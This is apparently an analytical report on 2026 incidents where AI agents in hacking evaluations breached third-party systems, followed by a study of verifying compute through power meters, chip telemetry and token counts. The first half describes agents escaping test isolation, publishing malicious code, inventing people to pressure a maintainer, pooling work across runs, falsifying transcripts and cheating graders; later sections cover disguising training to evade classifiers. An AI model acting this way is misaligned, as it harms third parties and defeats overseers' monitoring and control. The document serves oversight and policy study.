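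Trying to open an outside web page from one of these machines before the first run would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, because the page would have loaded. Anthropic also thought that live monitoring or a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs would have helped. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of a 1,881-action run, so the evidence appeared early, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended.

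In September, Anthropic reported that the AI agents it had used in the July search for relevant transcripts had missed some. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. That brought the total to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

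Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The July count had the same weakness as the office agent's signed log, which was genuine but incomplete. The September result is much stronger. But Anthropic searched its own records and used a Claude model to judge other Claude models, so the search would score badly on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for independence of tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search of this size, and that a company has a legal duty to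 report an incident only once it knows about it.

Anthropic also revised its explanation in the longer assessment. Based on the models' written reasoning, it had written in July that they took the real systems for part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had shown each tool result from the PyPI run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases.

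Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks transcripts for sabotage and recklessness after a run. It would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. That reasoning would not affect a log of network connections, which matters when choosing which record to check. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

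Other developers had the same problem with the same supplier. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular had notified it on 29 July of a test mistakenly connected to the internet, in which a model attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports the same problem with a model from Meta. Irregular stressed, correctly, that none of this was a "sandbox escape", but that also means that three developers had relied on Irregular's environment being closed, and apparently none of them had tested it.

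### Isolation that the models got past

OpenAI had isolated its test environment from the internet, but its models got past the isolation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. A simple connection test beforehand would not have revealed the weakness. To find it, OpenAI would have needed someone to attack the environment as persistently as the models did.

Records made during the runs revealed the problem more than once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent with disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had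 found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had internet access again. They compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data (also reported in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. It connected that activity to the intrusion on 20 July, when it sent Hugging Face some credentials its agents had collected and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Hugging Face therefore had its own record of the breach and had acted on it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

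OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The June alert is also a reason for caution, because a warning doesn't help if the people who receive it let the run continue.

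Transcripts were less reliable here than in Anthropic's case. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They estimated that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI, however, reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. An auditor in their position would want a second log that the agents could not access, for the reason Dai and colleagues demonstrated with altered records.

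### An open connection with a written boundary

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the sandbox was meant to protect the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. Only the instructions limited what agents could do online. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

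AISI ran its exercises 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't independent events. This agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

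On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The alert was also partly luck, because the use of Tor triggered it, not the attempted attack. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report, which shows that a member of the public warned that the code was malware when the agent was still at work.

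AISI intended the internet to be available, so a connection test could only have confirmed that it was. A list of permitted sites might have blocked some of the actions. But an agent may need GitHub to download a tool, and this agent also used GitHub to submit malicious code, so a monitor would have had to examine what the agent was doing there. AISI had no live monitor built for this purpose. It found the 19 actions afterwards, through automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading.

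That count also depends on which actions AISI treated as out of scope. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's admission that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Deceiving a stranger to plant malicious code is out of scope under any sensible reading. Registering an account with an outside service, which GPT-5.6 Sol did, is a less clear case. Under Zhao and colleagues' test for an auditable claim, AISI would have had to settle such cases in writing before the first run.

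Clearer instructions would probably have helped, though not reliably. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When it came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. These replays started when the model was well into its plan, so an instruction at the beginning might work better. But a run can continue for well over a thousand actions after the prompt, and this experiment suggests that a model's recent activity can affect its behavior more than what it read earlier.

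### What testers now check

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, which is a better test for a failure like OpenAI's. During the evaluation, a live monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise should alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside that scope.

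Anthropic also wants boundaries phrased as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. The old wording, that Claude had no internet access, became false and gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in every evaluation where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. That rule might have stopped the run after an alert like the one on 27 June, if OpenAI had classed it as that severe. AISI is building finer network controls and will require a positive reason for granting internet access.

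These measures let outsiders check little for themselves, because the developer or its supplier still writes the records. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and includes access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators worked from data the company supplied, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. An outside auditor could easily repeat a connection test, which would have caught the fault in Irregular's environments. But such a test can't show that a capable model won't find another way out.

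### Whether less effort would have kept agents in bounds

The OpenAI incident is the best available evidence on how optimizing harder affects whether an AI stays within its limits. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with a range of limits on how many tokens they could spend on reasoning, some far above what OpenAI's customers can use. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave messages for one another, and the group that formed through these messages attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the more an agent could reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message exchange.

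Task difficulty also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent with a very large budget and a task it can't solve as intended has plenty of time to look for other ways.

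Some agents kept working after they had the right answer, which is very close to the problem of the enchanted broomstick that never stops pouring. They had obtained the correct flag by cheating, but had read that the grader might also check how they got it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra work gained them nothing.

A cap on reasoning would almost certainly have reduced the damage. In Anthropic's PyPI run, for example, Mythos 5 published its malicious package at around action 1,400, so a limit of 1,000 actions would have prevented the publication. But the model had reached the internet at action 30 and had decided on the package by action 69. A cap low enough to prevent the first breach of scope would probably have made the exercise useless.

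OpenAI's finding also doesn't show that harder reasoning makes each step more dangerous. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance *p* of going out of bounds at every step. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, this comes to about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Longer runs would have more breaches even if the agent's behaviour never changed. Capping the number of steps would lower the risk for each run, but the total risk would not fall if the tester made up the lost steps with more runs, because ten runs of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one run of 1,000.

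The agents' cooperation further weakens a cap on individual runs. OpenAI found that they pooled work and computing power across separate evaluations. In one case that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part in the exchange. To limit such a group, OpenAI would have had to cap the whole evaluation's effort or keep the agents separate, which is a scope limit that had already failed.

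Effort and difficulty are also hard to separate, because an agent with an unsolvable task tends to use its whole budget. OpenAI did not report how often agents went out of bounds on the same task under different budgets. If impossible tasks are the main cause, testers could remove them or reward agents for giving up, without changing the budgets. AISI's experience suggests that this would help but not be enough. Some of its prompts wrongly made the task look unsolvable within the permitted scope, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed.

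Changing the agents' instructions and software may achieve more than a cap. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness that OpenAI uses for customers. The experiments were preliminary, and a model that behaves well in a test built after the incident may behave differently in a new situation.

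A strict cap would also defeat the purpose of these evaluations, which is to find out what a model can do when it tries as hard as possible. Testers could instead use the token count as an alarm. If a run has used far more tokens than any successful attempt at a similar task, someone could pause it and read the transcript before letting it continue. The count wouldn't show whether the agent had left the sandbox. It would have given no warning at action 30 of the PyPI run, but it could have alerted testers long before action 1,400.

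## A power meter and chip readings at a data centre

The operator's own software counts tokens, so an inspector who doesn't trust the operator needs a record from another source. Electricity can provide one, because every arithmetic operation on a chip uses energy and the inspector can fit a meter to the power supply, where the site's software can't alter it. Dividing the total energy by the least energy that one operation can take gives a ceiling on the number of operations:

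*C* ≤ *E* / *r*

*C* is the number of operations, *E* is the energy in joules, and *r* is the lowest possible energy per operation, also in joules.

Suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts for a day, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹¹ joules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate that much power with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a lowest cost of 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The ceiling for the day is therefore:

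(8.64 × 10¹¹) / (0.51 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The true figure would be well below this. The researchers obtained 0.51 picojoules by having a chip that was already running do extra multiplications of zeros in an 8-bit number format. These multiplications compute nothing useful, and the figure leaves out the chip's idle power. When they counted all the energy the chip drew, each operation used at least 0.786 picojoules, which lowers the ceiling to 1.1 × 10²⁴. When they ran parts of a real language model on real text, each extra operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, which lowers it to 3.4 × 10²³. Some of the 10 megawatts would also go to cooling and other equipment.

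At the lowest energy per operation, the site could reach 10²⁵ operations, a training threshold in the EU AI Act, in about six days. At the energy per operation for language models, it would need about a month. An inspector who wants a safe ceiling on the number of operations has to use the lower figure, measured on the most efficient chips at the site. Kimpson and colleagues used Nvidia's A100, which is older than the H100, and a more efficient chip would raise the ceiling.

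### How much hidden work a meter leaves possible

Most data centres have permitted work to do, so the inspector will usually want to know whether anything else ran alongside it. In the setting that Kimpson and colleagues analysed, the operator declares a workload and the inspector reads a trusted meter. They asked how much undeclared work could have run without pushing the energy above what the declared work might honestly have used. They express the answer as a ratio, β:

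β = (largest number of hidden operations that the meter can't rule out) / (operations the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format)

Both numbers cover the same period. A β of 0.1 means the inspector can't rule out hidden work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity. It doesn't mean that a tenth of the work was hidden or that there is a 10% chance of cheating.

The researchers calculated that, with only the meter and a check on the number format of the declared work, β is at most 1.16. In a test on a real A100, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without exceeding the honest energy limit, so the true β for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip handles some number formats faster than others. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42% of the machine's capacity and the remaining 58% runs hidden work at double speed,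 which gives 1.16.

The meter is this weak because the energy cost of an operation varies so much. On the A100 it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. The number format changed the cost by a factor of 13.5, the values being multiplied by 1.88, and the place where the chip stored them by only 1.04. Even with a 16-bit format, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the same energy could correspond to very different amounts of work. The energy limit on hidden work is:

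hidden operations ≤ [(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *D* + Δ*E*] / *r*ₕ

*D* is the number of declared operations, each of which uses between *r*₀ and *r*₁ of energy. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about energy not used for computing, such as idle power, and *r*ₕ is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free, and β is the lower of the two limits. An inspector can tighten the energy limit by learning more about any of these quantities.

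| What the inspector knows, with each row adding to the one above | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from rerunning it on similar chips at the same speed and voltage | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model parts in the experiment | 0.071 |
| That the chips were warm and loaded throughout, so their idle power can't have been very low | 0.059 |

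Only the top row is achievable today. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the inspector knows how fast the operator's chips were running; otherwise, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues found no currently deployable method for establishing that speed. The last two rows depend on assumptions that a real operator might violate. The rerun must also match the original energy use to within 0.05 picojoules per operation, which is plausible for chips of the same model but untested for others.

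At Nvidia's published speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s can do about 8.6 × 10²³ operations a day. If the A100 results held for the whole site, a β of 1.16 would allow roughly 10²⁴ hidden operations a day, enough to reach 10²⁵ in ten days. With a β of 0.059, reaching 10²⁵ would take more than six months. But Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, using the chips' own energy counters, and have no formula yet for many chips that share power and cooling. An external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power delivery, which would add to the uncertainty.

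The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. If an operator declares a job and never runs it, the operator can use the energy allowed for that job on something else. The inspector therefore needs a separate way to check that declared jobs ran, much as the auditor of the office agent needed the mail gateway's log to check the agent's own log.

### Recognising a training run

Most rules on compute concern training, so the inspector also needs to know what kind of work used the energy. Proposals to verify such rules through the hardware go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under the paper's plan, software built into each AI chip would save a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory at random times and record a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data and settings, and the inspector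 would check that the recorded training would have produced the saved weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

The inspector would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 chips and spreads a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, which would occupy about 314 H100s. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding one from the past 30 days. A random inspection then has a 0.3% chance of finding evidence of the run, and 771 inspections a year have a 90% chance of finding it at least once:

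1 − (1 − 0.00298)⁷⁷¹ ≈ 0.90

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size across ten million chips worldwide, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged a gap in the plan. AI chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and in 2023 there was no reliable way to tell these from training. Some chips would have to be exempt from saving weights, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored. Three studies from 2026 address this problem with readings taken at the site's power supply, inside the chip and on the chip's power cable.

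When many chips train a model together, they draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, usually lacks a common rhythm because requests start and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the training rhythm in the power supplied to a simulated site. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a slowly changing frequency.

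The researchers generated 200 five-minute power records for each of two versions of the site. In one version, a large training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. In the other, inference replaced that run. Eight small training jobs ran in the background in both versions. The researchers set the alarm to go off in 1% of the inference records. It then detected between 96% and 100% of the records with the large training run, depending on how far the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

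The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A slower meter would be enough to check the energy ceiling, which depends only on total energy use, but not to find the rhythm. The meter must also be between the chips and any equipment that smooths the site's power draw, because that equipment can remove the rhythm.

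A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for an inspector who reacts to every alarm. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence over a whole day, which reduced false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days.

They then assumed an operator who knew the detection method and tried to hide training. The strongest form of concealment hid it in 73% of the five-minute records, but the day-long test still caught 87% of such runs. Concealment also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and another form of concealment required 267% more. Even the 93% increase would nearly double the energy used to train the same model, and that energy would count against the site's ceiling.

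These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet repeated them at a working data centre. The training part of the model uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and didn't check it against real power records. Some ordinary work, such as large batches of inference, also has a regular rhythm and could make an honest operator look guilty. If a site is allowed small training runs, the method can't tell whether the rhythm comes from one of these or how large the run is.

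Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to large data-centre chips. The runs included AI training and inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A program trained on these recordings correctly classified 98.2% of half-minute periods as AI training or other work. It also worked on chip models that were not in its training examples. The readings don't reveal the AI model's weights or data, which makes operators more likely to accept this monitoring.

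The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. If that rate held at a site with 10,000 chips, the program would produce almost 900,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to combine readings over time and across chips, or set a stricter threshold and miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari also wrote 20 families of disguised training programs and tested the classifier on each family after it had learned only from the others. It recognised an average of 95% of the disguised training when the disguise didn't exploit knowledge of the classifier. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection ranged from 43% to 87%. The classifier recognised disguised training across several chips much more easily, detecting at least 99.6%. That result matters more for large models, although the researchers tested at most eight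 chips at once.

All these figures assume the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the site's software could send the inspector invented readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protected hardware that reads the values, signs them and proves which monitoring software is running. Without it, the operator could falsify chip readings, just as an office agent could falsify a log of its own actions, and a better classifier wouldn't help.

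Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping an external probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The probe took ten million readings a second. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including for language models that were not in the classifier's training data.

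The researchers tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, which rose to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule aimed at that disguise. A new disguise might evade detection more often until someone studies it. The probe also needs physical access to each chip it monitors, and probably constant supervision, so it would be far more intrusive than one meter at the site's power supply.

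The percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies measured different things over different lengths of time. But they suggest that an operator would find it hard to cheaply hide a long training run on many chips. A short job on a single chip is easier to disguise, but it is also much less likely to produce a leading model.

### How ready the hardware is, and who could enforce a limit

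*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on compute through hardware. It rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Five are especially relevant here.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Other heavy computing can use similar power |
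| Workload classification | Deployable where operators cooperate; near-term where they might cheat | Little testing against deliberate evasion |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
| Proof of training, as in Shavit's plan | Requires research and development | No efficient method with proven security |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Takes many people and can't be continuous |

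The later studies fill some of the gaps that Ansari identified. In April, no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power readings. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported one, but only for a simulated site. Rahman and Tajdari tested evasion systematically, but their method still needs protected hardware. Neither study would justify rating power monitoring or classification as "deployable" against an operator who cheats.

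Counting operations on the chip would solve much of the problem that β measures, because the inspector would no longer have to infer them from energy. The H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations. But its designers intended them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If that is right, inspectors will depend on power meters and physical visits for most of the coming decade.

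A meter also works only at a site that inspectors know about, so an operator could avoid it by doing the work at a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located data centres containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could link many more chips to the companies that owned them, but between hundreds of thousands and a few million had no known owner.

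At a known site, enforcement is simpler than measurement. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, four include measurements taken outside the chips. If the evidence remained unclear, inspectors could order the operator to switch off some of the chips and then check that they stayed off. As a last resort, someone could cut the power to the whole building. Such enforcement depends on a law or treaty that gives inspectors access and lets them act on what they find. Ansari found that compute rules in the EU and the United States had relied on companies' self-reported figures, so neither jurisdiction has yet shown how such an inspection would work.

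### Total compute and compute per task

A limit on a site's total compute differs from an intensity limit because the total depends on both how many tasks the site runs and how hard it works on each one. A meter reading combines the two. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates for AI, puts a short chat answer at about 0.34 watt-hours, so a million such answers would use about 340 kilowatt-hours. A single search using 340 H100s for an hour would use about the same amount, counting a kilowatt for each chip and its share of the site's equipment.

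Ordinary tasks already vary very widely in how much energy they use. *TokWatt* gives 4.7 watt-hours for an answer that involves extended reasoning and 150 for a task handed to an AI agent, although the agent figure comes from only one source. At 10 megawatts, the meter would show the same daily total for about 700 million short answers as for 1.6 million agent tasks.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) also found that reasoning takes much more energy. On Nvidia's B200 chips, solving problems with reasoning used an average of 25 times as much energy per response as conversation, and 23 times as much with one model that could work in both modes. Microsoft Research's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives two reasons why long reasoning uses so much more energy: the model produces more tokens, and the chips can serve fewer requests at the same time. Because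 serving fewer requests at once also changes the energy per token, an inspector can't simply convert a power reading into the length of the model's reasoning.

Knowing the number of requests would help only a little. Suppose a site handles a million requests, of which 990,000 are short answers and 10,000 are agent tasks. By *TokWatt*'s figures, they would use about 1.8 megawatt-hours, or an average of 1.8 watt-hours each. A million moderately long answers could produce the same average with no agent tasks.

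Real use may be almost as uneven. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) reports that the most demanding 1% of its simulated requests used 22.6% of the electricity. On average, each used about 29 times as much as one of the other requests. An intensity limit would mainly concern these demanding requests, but if they doubled their energy use, the site's total would rise by less than a quarter, which a busy day could also explain.

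A site permitted only to serve customers would break its terms by starting a large training run, which is a long optimization that changes the model. Classifiers that distinguish training from inference could reveal the run even if the site stayed within its total energy limit, but they can't show what the new model is for. Shavit pointed out that training a beneficial model and training one for crime can require the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. To check a limit on the purpose of training, the inspector would also need the code and data.

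For a model in use, the classifiers give almost no information about how hard it is optimizing, because they put a one-line answer and a week-long search in the same category. Yet a finished model can often do more if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways to govern models in use, describes present compute governance as governance of training. It notes that such extra reasoning and repeated attempts can sometimes use as much compute as a small training run. An inspector could miss this entirely at a site that correctly declared all its work as inference. Ansari adds that the boundary between training and inference may become less reliable as the two come to use chips in more similar ways.

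A site meter has one advantage over limits on individual runs when agents pool their work, as OpenAI's did, because it covers all the compute they use at the site, however they divide it. The site's ceiling therefore also limits the largest search that could run there. In the 10-megawatt example, no search could exceed 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a day, but one search could still use as much energy as 1.6 million ordinary agent tasks. To set a useful limit on each task, the inspector would need a record of how much compute each request or customer used.

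## Counting compute by request and by customer

Companies that sell access to AI models already record each request, because they bill by it. When a customer's program sends a request to Anthropic's API, the reply includes counts of the tokens in the request, the tokens in the answer and the reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working towards its answer. It also includes a count of cached tokens, which are input that the provider saved from an earlier request and didn't have to process again. OpenAI, Google and Amazon supply similar counts, according to *Beyond Training*, in which Ansari applied the hardware review's method to models in use.

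Providers also set quotas. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed a customer on its first tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and a customer on its fourth tier 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. Like a data centre's energy ceiling, a quota limits total use but not the effort put into any one task. Even the first tier allowed about 43 million input tokens a day, and a customer could use them all on a single problem.

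A setting for reasoning effort comes closer to an intensity limit. Google's Gemini 3 models have four levels, from minimal to high, and a customer who wants one modest attempt at a gym booking could choose the lowest. But an agent may send hundreds of requests during one task, so low effort on each doesn't prevent a long search. To limit the whole task, someone has to add up its requests. The provider's counts don't necessarily show which requests belong together, so the customer's software would have to label them.

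### Who writes the count

A customer can check part of the bill by counting the tokens in the request and the answer, if the provider publishes its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They usually can't do this for reasoning tokens. OpenAI gives customers only a summary of the reasoning. Google's API returns a signature, a code that lets Google recognise the reasoning as its own model's work if the customer sends it back. Anthropic lets customers choose between the full reasoning, a summary and a signature alone. A customer can't recount the tokens from a signature.

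*Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which customers struggled to detect inflated token counts or the substitution of a different model for the one they had paid for. A provider that charges by the token has an obvious motive to overcount, but under a legal limit on effort it would gain by undercounting. Customers would then get smaller bills and have no reason to complain, so their complaints would be least useful to a regulator in detecting the undercounting it is concerned about.

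The office agent's auditor could compare the agent's log with a mail gateway that another team ran, but in this case the same company runs the model, counts the tokens and sends the bill. Aun and colleagues propose two meters, one where requests enter the service and one inside the software that runs the model. Their token counts must agree exactly, and each request adds an entry to a log that the operator can add to but not rewrite. The second meter would reveal a fault in the first, but the operator controls both, so their records are independent only if an outsider takes control of one meter.

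### Twenty ways to govern a model in use

Token counts and quotas are among the twenty mechanisms that Ansari rated. Fifteen have a commercial technical basis, meaning at least one large provider already runs the underlying technology as a product. Ansari rated two of the other five as near-term (roughly two to three years away), two as needing five to ten years of research, and one as speculative. Ansari's evidence came from documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

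Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against someone trying to defeat it. The analysis covers four roles, each at three levels of resources, for twelve cases in total. The roles are the developer, the deployer who runs the service, the user, and a person who retrains the model or builds software around it. The mechanisms most relevant to compute fared as follows.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
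|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | Deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens | Deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Customer identity and request tracing | Deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | Deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Proof from protected hardware of which model ran | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Mathematical proof that a stated computation took place | Needs research | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
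| Energy use for each request | Speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The mechanisms work best against ordinary users. Of the twenty, thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Protected hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits offer partial protection in that case, and the other seventeen are inadequate. Most of the mechanisms depend on the deployer's cooperation.

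"Deployable" therefore means only that a provider could switch the technology on for a regulator, not that the regulator could trust the results. One of the fifteen, reporting the results of capability tests, qualifies only as self-reporting by the company, because no provider offers results that an outsider can verify cryptographically. The evidence also dates quickly. Ansari used documentation from 22 May 2026, and OpenAI had scheduled one of the testing products in that documentation to close on 30 November.

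The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. When in doubt, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Ansari had rated both deployable, so the second rater's view would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 when near misses earned partial credit and 0.53 when they didn't. With only seven mechanisms in the sample, neither figure is very precise. Ansari also based the analysis of adversaries on documents and didn't try to defeat the mechanisms in practice.

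### Why equal token counts can mean unequal work

An honest token count can still be a poor measure of compute. The same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models, and Aun and colleagues cite a finding that the count for identical text varies up to fifteenfold between languages. The work behind each token varies too. For a short prompt, it is roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

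A model's active parameters are the weights it uses for a given token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations on a model with 8 billion active parameters and 4 × 10¹⁴ on one with 200 billion. An auditor who knows the token count but not the model's size could easily misestimate the compute by a factor of 25.

Long conversations take more compute because the model reads its stored record of the earlier text each time it produces a token. Aun and colleagues calculated that this reading accounts for 42% of the cost of a typical job with 1,800 input and 420 output tokens. Yet the usual billing method sets one price for input tokens and another for output tokens, with no separate charge for this reading.

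The cost of a token also depends on who else is using the chips. To produce the next token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it can read them once and produce a token for each of many requests at the same time. The memory traffic for each token is:

*ρ* = *W* / *n* + *K*

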